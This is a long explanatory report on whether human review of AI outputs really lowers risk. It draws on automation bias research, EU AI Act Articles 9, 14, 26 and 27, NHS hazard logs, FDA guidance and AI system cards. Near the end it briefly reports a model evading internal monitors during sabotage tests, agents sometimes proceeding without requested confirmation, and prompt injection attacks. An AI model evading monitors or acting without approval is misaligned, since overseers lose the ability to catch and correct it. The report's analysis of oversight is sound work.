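# Human review as a claimed mitigation in AI risk assessments

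## What does it mean to count human review as a mitigation?

Human review is the practice of having a person check an AI system's output or proposed action, with the power to accept, change or reject it. Developers of AI systems and the organisations that use them rely on it to catch errors. In risk assessments, they often count it as a mitigation, meaning a measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of a harm. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. How much protection human review gives depends on how often the reviewer notices that an output is wrong. Psychologists and engineers were studying that question in cockpits and control rooms long before people began reviewing language model outputs.

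### A doctor's check in a risk assessment

Some hospitals now use language models to help answer messages patients send through online portals. The model drafts a reply from the message and parts of the patient's record. A doctor then edits and sends the draft, or discards it and writes a new reply. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* counted 35 studies of such drafts from 2023 to 2025 and found that the live pilots ran mainly in software from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records.

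*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* gives an example involving a patient with knee and elbow pain. The draft was 103 words long and the physician's reply was 59. As printed, the draft already ends with a notice that a named person "reviewed and edited" it, so the draft included the claim of review before the physician had worked on it.

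In a Dutch case, a clinician's check changed the medical advice in an AI-drafted reply. A patient recovering from norovirus was about to send in a stool sample, and the draft advised waiting until three weeks had passed. The clinician saw that the sample was for calprotectin, a marker of gut inflammation, and told the patient to wait four. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, which reports the case, followed 100 clinicians for 16 weeks. They started from the draft in 58% of the 919 messages they sent, and kept more than a tenth of the suggested text in fewer than half of those. This much editing suggests that the clinicians were reading the drafts, but it doesn't show how many of the wrong drafts they caught, because a change of tone and a corrected dose both count as edits.

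If a hospital in England assessed the risks of this tool, two NHS standards would apply, DCB0129 for the manufacturer and DCB0160 for the organisation that deploys the product. Both require a safety case and a hazard log, as *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) notes. A hazard log is a table of things that could go wrong. Medelic, a vendor of patient-triage software, lists the usual columns on its blog: the hazard and the harm it could do, an initial rating that multiplies severity by likelihood, the existing controls, and the risk left over. The Irish health service teaches much the same method, and eHealth Ireland's *Digital Health Clinical Safety Overview* tells staff to rate each risk again after mitigation.

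As an illustration with invented scores, suppose an assessor gives the hazard "patient receives unsafe advice from an AI-drafted reply" a severity of 3 and a likelihood of 3, which multiply to a risk score of 9. In eHealth Ireland's colour bands, a 9 is orange, an undesirable level that staff should try to reduce. The assessor then writes "clinician reviews every draft before sending" in the controls column and lowers the likelihood to 1. Severity stays at 3 because bad advice that gets through does just as much harm. The residual risk, which is the risk that remains once all the mitigations are in place, is therefore 3. That score is green, or tolerable where further reduction is impractical.

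The model is as error-prone as it was before. The fall from 9 to 3 rests entirely on a prediction that doctors will stop most of the unsafe drafts, and nothing in the arithmetic supports that prediction. The process does allow someone to check for evidence. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* lists "evaluating the evidence that clinical risks have been mitigated or accepted" among the activities a clinical safety officer may carry out or oversee. But in Hardian Health's *Risk Frameworks Beyond ISO 14971*, a consultant on medical software writes that teams sometimes assume a "human-in-the-loop" mitigates risk automatically. This is one consultant's experience, not a survey, but the assumption is easy to make because teams have to enter a control on the form and a doctor's check qualifies.

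Some evidence favours human review. Clinicians also check notes produced by speech-recognition software. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation tools in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites a fall in clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review. If checking patient messages worked as well, a large cut in the likelihood score would be fair.

The party that claims a mitigation is not always the one that must carry it out. According to NHS guidance, DCB0129 requires a manufacturer to tell the deploying organisation about any risk controls transferred to it, and the deployer must then assess and implement them. Concentric Health's *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template*, written for a digital consent form rather than an AI product, has a section for such local mitigations. With AI drafts, the vendor can count the doctor's check as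 a mitigation in its own log, while the hospital has to provide the doctor's time.

### Approving, monitoring and auditing

Human review is one part of human oversight, the wider duty of monitoring an AI system and intervening in it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers, offers a working definition of oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Under this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely or less severe, so signing every draft is effective only if it reduces harm to patients.

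People use the phrase "human in the loop" for arrangements that protect against different things. In the patient-message case, a doctor approves each output and so has a chance to catch every error before it reaches a patient, but this takes the doctor's time on every message. Someone who monitors a running system, such as a control room operator, lets it act and steps in when something looks wrong. This works only for faults that can be noticed while there is still time to act. An auditor checks a sample afterwards. Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* describes this arrangement for chest X-rays, where a person regularly checks only some of the AI's readings. An audit doesn't help a patient whose X-ray the system has already misread, but it can show how often the system is wrong, so that someone can retrain or withdraw it.

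Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-generated report on a particular patient, from systemic oversight, such as a designer watching for a gradual loss of accuracy across many patients. They add a compliance layer, such as a hospital officer who can order retraining based on patient reports. If a risk assessment lists only "human oversight", readers can't tell which of these it means, and so can't tell which errors anyone is able to stop.

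### Automation bias

The main reason to doubt the doctor's check is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated output more than the evidence warrants. Article 14 of the AI Act mentions it by name. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong automated advice, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

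Both errors can happen with patient messages. If the Dutch clinician had sent the three-week advice without looking up which test the patient was having, that would have been a commission error, because the clinician would have followed the draft even though information in the record contradicted it. An omission error could occur if a patient writes about a headache and the draft gives sensible advice about painkillers but does not ask whether she has hit her head. The doctor finds nothing false in the draft and sends it. In the setting that *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality* examined, the model had access to medications but not to clinic notes, and the notable weaknesses of its drafts included failure to ask appropriate follow-up questions. *For the record* points out that omissions are also harder to catch on review, because the reader has to recognise what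 is absent.

Alberdi (2009) argues that words such as "over-reliance" can misdescribe why people err with computer support and so lead to the wrong remedy. If the cause is excessive trust, more training seems the right response, but several mechanisms produce the same mistakes and training does not address all of them. This matters for risk assessments because someone writing one can easily add "staff will receive training" beside "clinician reviews every draft".

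### Where the concern came from

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on process plants and flight decks, is the classic statement of the problem. It describes designers who regard human operators as unreliable and try to remove them. The designers leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the system and taking over when it fails.

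The operator is badly placed both to take over and to monitor. Manual skill and the ability to recall knowledge about the plant fade without use, so even an experienced operator may be out of practice after months of monitoring. Yet he takes over just when something has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual. Vigilance studies had also shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making the operator keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

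Bainbridge argued that an operator has "an impossible task" if he must check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it decides better and faster than he does. He cannot verify its decisions in real time, so he can only judge whether they look acceptable. If human judgment was not adequate for making them in the first place, it is unclear which decisions he should accept.

Bainbridge's argument applies less to a doctor reviewing a drafted reply than people who cite the paper sometimes suggest. The doctor practises medicine all day, does not have to stabilise a plant within seconds, and can open the patient's record before replying. Hospitals also don't adopt drafting tools because the model has better clinical judgment than the doctor, so the doctor does not quite face the "impossible task" Bainbridge described. The argument about fading skill may apply later on. Bainbridge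 reported a concern that the operators of her day relied on skills from years of manual control, which their successors could not be expected to have. A doctor who has only ever edited drafts would be in the same position as those successors.

Bainbridge argued mostly from the nature of the work, but in the 1990s a group of psychologists began to measure what happened, mainly in simulated cockpits. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues traced both kinds of error to people using automated cues as a shortcut instead of actively searching for information. They tested professional pilots in flight scenarios where each kind of error could occur. In the best-known result from this line of work, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, even though they had five other indicators to check it against, according to a retelling in Aviation Today's *Safety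 in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000).

An experiment that Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA, is the most useful here because it had a comparison group without any automation. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. Over eight simulated flights, 100 events called for a button press. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid was right on 88 events, silent on six, and wrong on six. The experimenters told these students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

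Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students who had no aid missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong recommendations, although the correct answer was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They did this even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%. Telling reviewers that a system makes mistakes may therefore not be enough, even if they believe it. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map tended to make more errors of both kinds.

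In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka tested several remedies. Adding a second crew member made no measurable difference to either kind of error, and neither did telling participants that they must verify every recommendation or displaying the word "Verify" on the screen beside each one. A briefing on automation bias reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of six under ordinary training to 2.59, but did not change omission errors.

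The participants were undergraduates earning course credit on an unfamiliar task, and the joystick took up much of their attention. This matters because *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the field, found that automation complacency, a closely related lapse in monitoring, occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention. A doctor who clears her inbox between appointments is closer to that condition than one who sets aside an hour for it. Experiments with current AI systems are a better guide to the size of the effect than a 1990s flight simulator, but the distinction between the two kinds of error comes from this work.

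### Three levels of effectiveness

In the same experiment, students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 without it. Automation can therefore improve overall results even when it causes automation bias, and a hospital might reasonably accept some missed errors in exchange for better replies on average. That supports using the tool, but it doesn't show that human review catches the tool's errors, which it must do to count as a mitigation.

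Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways in which oversight can be effective, each more demanding than the last. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, a person identifies inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, people correct the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone well enough that human and AI together do better than either would alone.

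The last two can be far apart, as they were in Skitka's study. The students caught the aid's error on an average of 5.64 of the 12 events where it failed, a little under half, but they also went wrong on about five of the 88 events where the aid was right. These gains and losses almost cancelled out, so the students' accuracy with the aid was very close to the 88% that the aid would have scored alone.

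When people lower a score in a hazard log because "clinician reviews every draft", they are claiming that the doctor will usually notice and change an unsafe draft. They are not claiming that the doctor and model together will write better replies than the doctor would alone, so most of what follows concerns error detection. According to Gaube and colleagues, catching and fixing errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the particular reviewer can spot them, and whether the interventions available to her work.

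## What does Article 14 of the EU AI Act require of human oversight?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A provider develops a system, or commissions its development, and markets it under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. In the patient-message example, the software supplier would be the provider and the hospital the deployer.

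*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains that a system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Or its use can fall within an area listed in Annex III, such as education, credit scoring or asylum. A tool that drafts replies to patients could qualify under Annex I if it counted as a medical device. If it qualified under neither annex, Article 14 would not apply to it, though a hospital could still count a doctor's check of the drafts as a mitigation.

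### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. It marks no changes made by the Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law that the EU passed that month.

The main duty, in paragraph 1, is for the provider to design and develop the system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use.

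The purpose of human oversight under paragraph 2 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular those that persist after the provider has met the other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data and accuracy. The paragraph also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Someone who approves outputs without reading them is arguably misusing the system, and a provider would struggle to argue that this was unforeseeable, because paragraph 4 mentions automation bias.

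Under paragraph 3, oversight must be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build the measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider of software that ranks job applicants might block any rejection until a recruiter has opened the application, or instruct employers to have a second recruiter look at a sample of the rejections. The second option resembles the transfer of risk controls under the NHS standards.

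Paragraph 4 lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". For the recruiter they would mean roughly this:

- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults. She might need to know that it handles foreign qualifications badly.
- Remain aware of automation bias.
- Interpret the output correctly. A score of 80 could be a position relative to other applicants or a predicted chance of success in the job.
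- Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a safe halt, with a "stop" button or something similar.

These abilities cover much of what a reviewer needs to catch and fix an error, but none concerns time. A recruiter could have all five and still have to confirm 400 rankings in a morning.

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, in which a system recognises people at a distance, for example by matching faces in camera footage to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The second person adds less if both tend to miss the same errors. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national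 law considers it disproportionate. This is a large exception, because police forces and border agencies are obvious users of such systems.

This is the only paragraph of Article 14 that requires people to check each output before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, the provider can choose monitoring or later audits if those suit the risk, so a company can comply with Article 14 without having anyone review individual outputs.

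### What providers and deployers must each do

Article 14 works alongside a wider duty to manage risk. The European Commission's *Article 9* page sets out the risk management system that a provider must run throughout the life of a high-risk system. The residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be acceptable. This resembles the logic of a hospital's hazard log, but Article 9 also in effect ranks the measures a provider can take. The provider first reduces risks through design as far as is technically feasible. It then adds mitigations for the risks it can't eliminate, and gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. A provider that could fix a recurrent error in the model should therefore not leave it for a reviewer to catch.

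Article 9 also requires the provider to test the system before it goes on the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. The tests must ensure that the system meets all the requirements in the same section of the Act, including effective human oversight. On a natural reading, a provider should therefore test whether people who use the interface notice the system's errors. But Article 9 does not state this explicitly, and a provider might argue that testing the model's accuracy is enough.

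Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. The provider must consider the experience and training it can expect the deployer's staff to have, but it does not decide how many outputs each of them must check.

That decision belongs to the deployer, whose duties are listed on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority matters because a junior recruiter who spots a bad ranking is little use as a safeguard if only her manager may overrule it. The support requirement is the closest these articles come to a rule about the reviewer's time. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they implement the provider's oversight measures.

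Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions for use and monitor how the system operates. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk of the kind the Act defines, they must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use. Under Article 13, the instructions must cover, among other things, the level of accuracy the deployer can expect and the oversight measures (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act).

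Some deployers must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. Article 27 places this duty on public bodies, private bodies that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. A city that uses AI to help decide benefit claims would normally have to carry out the assessment, while a private firm that uses it to rank job applicants would normally not. The assessment must describe how the deployer will implement human oversight, and the deployer must notify the market surveillance authority of the results. Because the deployer only has to describe the oversight, the city could truthfully write "a caseworker reviews every recommendation" without knowing how many wrong recommendations its caseworkers catch.

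The Omnibus made this assessment easier to complete. Under the earlier text, which is on the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the assessment would complement any data protection impact assessment that already covered some of the same duties. Osborne Clarke explains that the deployer may now refer to the data protection assessment or copy parts of it. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warns in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the change could become a shortcut that narrows the assessment to data protection risks.

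ECNL, another campaign group, objects to a change in the general duty on AI literacy, the knowledge staff need to work with AI. Its *AI Omnibus* argues that organisations now only have to support literacy efforts, without guaranteeing the outcome, and that this weakens "human-in-the-loop" safeguards. The concern has less force for high-risk systems, because Article 26 still requires deployers of those systems, but not of other tools, to choose overseers with the necessary competence and training.

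### Effective oversight or awareness of bias?

Paragraph 1 of Article 14 requires a result: people must be able to oversee the system effectively. Paragraph 4(b) is much weaker, requiring the provider only to enable overseers to remain aware of a possible tendency to over-rely on the output. A provider could claim to meet this requirement by putting a page about automation bias in the manual. Awareness may not be enough to prevent over-reliance, since Skitka's briefing on the bias did not reduce omission errors.

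Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a simple notification requirement. They reject that reading because Article 14 makes effectiveness the legal standard. They argue that the requirement for effective oversight becomes meaningless if nobody assesses whether a measure worked. The article's structure supports their view. Paragraph 4 begins by stating that its purpose is to implement paragraphs 1 to 3, which makes it harder to read as a limit on the duty in those paragraphs.

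There is still a case for the narrower reading, because the legislators could have required providers to reduce automation bias but chose a softer verb. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the wording may reflect scientific uncertainty about what causes the bias in high-risk uses and how to remedy it. The drafting history doesn't settle the matter. The Commission's draft of April 2021 already mentioned automation bias, with little explanation. The European Parliament had referred to experiments on the subject in an opinion, but the final recitals contain no such explicit discussion.

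Automation bias is also the only cognitive bias that the Act names, which could lead providers to overcorrect. To show that they had addressed it, they might design interfaces that encourage overseers to doubt every output, and the overseers would then reject more correct ones. Those mistakes would harm the employer and any well-qualified applicant whom a suspicious recruiter turned down. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislators may have accepted such errors as a consequence of keeping decisions in human hands. The hazard log should still include them, because they are harms like any other.

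### Who is responsible for automation bias?

Article 14 places the duty on the provider, but automation bias occurs among the deployer's staff. Laux and Ruschemeier trace this mismatch to EU product safety law, which focuses on the supplier. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls the workload, the working environment, most of the training and who does the job. Psychologists count all four of the deployer's factors among the likely causes of the bias.

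Suppose a recruiter approves a bad AI ranking of candidates at the end of a ten-hour shift. The provider can point out that it warned the employer about automation bias, and the employer can point out that Article 26 doesn't mention it. Laux and Ruschemeier try to resolve this by reading Article 26 together with Article 14. They argue that if the bias matters enough to appear in Article 14, the "competence, training and authority" that Article 26 requires should include awareness of it. A deployer would then have to enable that awareness as far as it controls the causes of the bias.

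They call this reading possible and plausible, which seems about right. A deployer could reply that the legislators could have mentioned automation bias for deployers too, but did so only for providers. The deployer could also argue that fewer cases per shift would make mistakes less likely without making anyone more aware of bias, so even a duty to raise awareness would not oblige it to cut the workload. To require a lower workload, an authority would have to rely on "necessary support" or on the requirement that oversight be effective.

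### How could anyone prove it?

A provider that breaches Article 14 faces a substantial fine, but a regulator would first have to establish the breach. One bad decision is rarely enough to do that, because a recruiter who makes one may have deferred to the system's ranking or may have studied the application and made an honest mistake, and the record looks the same in both cases. Psychologists usually identify bias from many decisions under controlled conditions. Laux and Ruschemeier think re-creating those conditions afterwards would probably cost too much and take too long.

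Laux and Ruschemeier also consider a standardised test of a person's susceptibility to automation bias. The nearest precedent is the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure unconscious bias, but researchers still dispute how well it predicts behaviour. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that, for now, the only viable method is expert testimony about the conditions of oversight. An expert could look at what the provider told overseers about automation bias and check the time stamps on their decisions. Time stamps showing that a recruiter had confirmed several hundred rankings at four seconds each would make a psychological re-creation unnecessary.

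Such evidence depends on records. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 12, which Osborne Clarke also reproduce, requires the logs of remote biometric identification systems to identify the people who verified each result, but it doesn't require this for other high-risk systems. An employer could therefore have a complete log of the software's rankings but little record of what its recruiters did with them.

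Proof is difficult partly because people look for it only after something has gone wrong. A deployer that regularly planted known errors among the outputs and recorded how many its staff caught would already have the repeated observations that a court would otherwise lack. Article 14 does not expressly require deployers to do this.

### When the right answer is disputed

To show that an overseer wrongly accepted an output, someone has to know what the right output was. Laux and Ruschemeier show how hard this can be with a hiring example from Langer and colleagues. The provider of a selection tool sets its own fairness standard, which is that the selection rate for any minority group should be at least 80% of the rate for the group that does best. Ten women and ten men apply, and the tool selects three women and four men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's (0.30 / 0.40), so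 the tool fails its provider's standard.

The overseer may still look at the applications and decide, perhaps rightly, that the shortlist is fair. With so few applicants, inviting one more woman would raise the ratio from 75% to 100%, so the shortfall is weak evidence of unfairness. The provider's threshold doesn't bind her either. Article 14 requires her to protect fundamental rights, which here means following EU non-discrimination law, and courts applying that law have relied more on context than on fixed statistical cut-offs. If she leaves the shortlist unchanged, an outsider can't easily tell whether she used her judgment or just accepted the system's output.

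Laux and Ruschemeier add that court proceedings have no independent right answer, because a judgment can only be assessed through another legal procedure. This problem affects some kinds of oversight much more than others. Whether a drug dose is wrong doesn't depend on who reviews it, and a hospital can count how many wrong doses a doctor catches. An employer or a court would have to agree on a written definition of unfairness before it could start counting unfair outputs.

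### A different test in data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data, with exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. To stay outside Article 22, an organisation has to show that a person was meaningfully involved. Laux and Ruschemeier write that it remains unclear how much involvement is enough, and that an outsider can hardly ever prove that a human really made the decision.

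The EU Court of Justice's 2023 SCHUFA ruling concerned a German credit agency whose scores lenders use. As Laux and Ruschemeier explain it, the Court asked whether the final loan decision was decisively based on the automated score. If it was, the decision can count as automated even if someone at the bank had full power to decide otherwise.

A bank could therefore comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. Its system might be well designed, and its staff might be trained, aware of automation bias and authorised to overrule the score, but follow it anyway. The AI Act articles mostly concern what people are able to do, while the SCHUFA test concerns how much the score determined the outcome. The score's influence on the outcome is closer to what risk assessors need to know, but not identical to it. Loan officers who nearly always agree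 with an accurate score may be checking it carefully, and their rate of agreement alone does not show whether they would catch a wrong one.

### Dates, guidelines and standards

None of the high-risk duties described here apply yet, so the arguments about Article 14 have not been tested in enforcement. The duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

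The Commission is still working on its guidance. Its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were due by 2 February 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, and it released a draft in May. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They concern classification, and the Commission intends to issue separate guidelines on the requirements themselves, including Article 14.

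The draft guidelines cover human involvement, among other subjects, according to the consultancy Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Under the Act itself, having a person make the final decision does not remove a system from the high-risk class, since Article 14(4)(b) refers specifically to high-risk systems that provide "information or recommendations for decisions to be taken by natural persons". An employer therefore can't avoid the rules for high-risk systems just by having a recruiter approve each ranking.

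Laux and Ruschemeier worry about a narrower exemption in Article 6(3), which applies to some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm. One condition covers systems that are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify, and the Act sets no standard for what the human reviewer must do. Automation bias could make this review ineffective, but the duty to address that bias no longer applies once a system is exempt. Laux and Ruschemeier propose requiring providers to check their safeguards against Article 14(4)(b) before claiming the exemption.

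Much of the practical detail will come from harmonised standards, technical specifications that providers can follow to show that they meet the Act's requirements. The one for oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's entry for it, gives the title of Part 3 as "Human oversight" and the end of the public enquiry in Germany as 7 October 2026. Older documents use other numbers and titles because the standards bodies rearranged the series. In December 2025 the Spanish supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), still listed oversight under Part 1, with logging and transparency. Part 1 now covers logging alone, according to *prEN 18229-1*, the catalogue entry for the draft from CEN, the European standards committee.

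The draft's table of contents, which DIN have published, goes further than the text of Article 14. It lists one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. Laux and Ruschemeier had suggested that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but they doubted that standards bodies would want to impose the cost on every high-risk system. Other clauses cover overload, limits on residual risk when deployers carry out the oversight measures, and the independence of the people who verify biometric matches. The headings do not show how demanding a test is or who must pass it, but a provider that had to test for automation bias would find it harder to rely on a warning in the manual.

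The wording could still change. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two European bodies that oversee the work, introduced a temporary measure to speed up AI standards by skipping the final formal vote after a positive enquiry. When they skip it, they will address comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. If they did so for Part 3, the first version could reach providers before known objections to its clauses on automation bias are resolved. According to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, Part 3 applies primarily to organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It would affect an employer or hospital that buys a finished system mainly through the provider's instructions, and the buyer would still decide how many outputs each reviewer has to check.

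## What do AI developers and deployers claim that human review will do?

AI developers make some of their most specific claims about human review in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Most of the figures in these reports describe what the system does, such as how often it asks permission before spending money. A risk assessor also needs the reviewer's hit rate, which is the share of wrong outputs or actions that the reviewer catches, but this figure is much harder to find.

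### Asking the user first

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, an AI agent, or a system that uses tools to carry out a task through a series of actions. It can browse websites, run code and use connected accounts, so it can also buy the wrong product or enter a user's private details into an online form. In *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI assures users that they are "always in control" because the agent asks permission before consequential actions and they can interrupt it at any point.

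OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI trained the agent to ask for confirmation before it finalises an action that affects the outside world, such as making a purchase or sending an email. The user can review what the agent has done, then approve, correct or redirect it. For sensitive settings, such as a logged-in bank account, OpenAI added Watch Mode, which pauses the agent if the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation. Watch Mode cannot confirm that a user who is present is reading what the agent does.

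OpenAI relies on the user more for some risks than for others. Against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions to the agent in content such as a web page, it lists six safeguards, four of which work without the user: safety training, automated monitors and filters, limits on network access, and switching off ChatGPT's memory. For the agent's own mistakes, and for cases where the agent fails to ask for confirmation when it should, OpenAI lists only confirmations and Watch Mode. In the second case the confirmation never appears, so unless Watch Mode is triggered, the user would have to notice the problem unprompted.

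OpenAI also lists Watch Mode as a safeguard against users who make harmful requests, which is odd because those same users do the supervising. Watch Mode might still slow down someone who wanted to run many harmful tasks at once, since each would need a person present.

In OpenAI's tests, the agent asked for confirmation before 91.0% of relevant actions. The company considers this an underestimate, because many of the apparent failures were errors in the evaluation. Among the most serious actions, the agent asked before 100.0% of financial transactions and permission changes, and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages. These are good results, but they measure only whether the agent asks. If it asks to buy the wrong product and the user approves, the test still counts a success.

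The control promised to users is also limited in another way. According to *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the AI Agent Index on MIT's website, the user must take part in some steps, such as checking out a shopping cart, but in some cases the agent can continue without the feedback it requested.

### What a confirmation policy changed

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of the company's models in simulated workplaces with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the model must stop and get the user's approval. The tasks involved email, messaging, sales and project management. OpenAI designed them to be awkward, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely.

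The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced a bad outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, in 18.8% of tests without the policy and 8.0% with it. Its rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% with the policy. Astra's overall rate of bad outcomes fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and its rate of data leaks rose slightly.

The policy therefore prevented about 11 bad outcomes per 100 tests with Sol. With Astra it prevented fewer than one, a difference that could be due to chance. A company that copied this control from its risk assessment for the older model would greatly overstate the control's benefit. Because the tests were adversarial, none of these rates applies directly to ordinary use. The tests show that the instruction to ask changed what the models did, but not whether an office worker who received the request would have refused a bad payment.

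OpenAI has since extended confirmations to agents called dots, which people watch much less closely. Dots, launched on 29 September 2026, run continuously on their own cloud computers and follow up by text message, email and Slack. OpenAI wrote a separate confirmation policy for them and strengthened it after testers posing as attackers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures. A user may have to decide whether to approve a step in a task she set days earlier and hasn't followed since.

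When Astra is used inside OpenAI, human reviewers can stop its work. Automated monitoring covers all use of Astra models with tools, and it pages someone when needed. This allows omission errors, because nobody is paged about behaviour that the monitor misses. OpenAI reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. Without such instructions, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions in OpenAI's evaluations.

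### The FDA's independent-review criterion

In American health care, a claim about human review can affect whether a regulator oversees a product. US law excludes software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device if the software meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from the US regulator of medicines and devices, explains how the agency interprets these criteria. Under the fourth criterion, the developer must intend for clinicians to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they rely primarily on their own judgment.

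The FDA recommends that, to meet this criterion, developers explain what the product is for, which data it needs, and how they built and validated the algorithm. It also recommends that the output include relevant facts about the individual patient and identify missing or corrupted data.

In one FDA example, software suggests treatments for end-stage kidney disease from practice guidelines. It passes because the clinician can see which guidelines it uses, how the patient's details match their criteria, and whether any expected data are missing. A tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails, even though its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, because the clinician can't tell which facts from the record it considered, which variables drove the recommendation, or whether the training cases resemble her patients.

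The FDA considers time more directly than Article 14 does. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis can't meet the criterion, because a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the alarm. But the guidance treats time mainly as a matter of clinical urgency. In the examples that pass, the clinician is "expected to have sufficient time and training". The criterion doesn't limit how many recommendations a hospital can give a clinician in a day.

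The FDA also asks for little evidence about the clinician's performance. It says developers may need to run usability tests "in some cases". Otherwise they can meet the criterion through disclosure, without measuring how many wrong recommendations clinicians catch.

The table compares the five claims.

| Claim | Harm addressed | Who reviews, and when | Time and information | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
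| ChatGPT agent asks for confirmation | Mistakes, prompt injection | User, before purchases, emails and similar actions | Agent pauses; user can check its current state | Agent asked before 91.0% of relevant actions; no user hit rate |
| Watch Mode | Mistakes, prompt injection, harmful requests | User, while the agent works in sensitive accounts | User must stay active and can follow the work | No result in the card's evaluation of mistakes |
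| Astra follows a confirmation policy | Unauthorised payments, messages and data leaks | User, before actions covered by the policy | Agent pauses for approval | Bad outcomes fell from 3.4% to 3.0%; no user hit rate |
| Monitoring of Astra pages people | Misaligned behaviour inside OpenAI | People able to stop the work, after an automated alert | Depends on what the monitor detects | Tests of the monitor, not of the people |
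| Clinician can review the basis of a recommendation | Reliance on wrong clinical advice | Clinician, before deciding | Non-urgent decisions; inputs, methods and validation disclosed | Usability tests in some cases; no hit rate required |

### Four conditions for effective oversight

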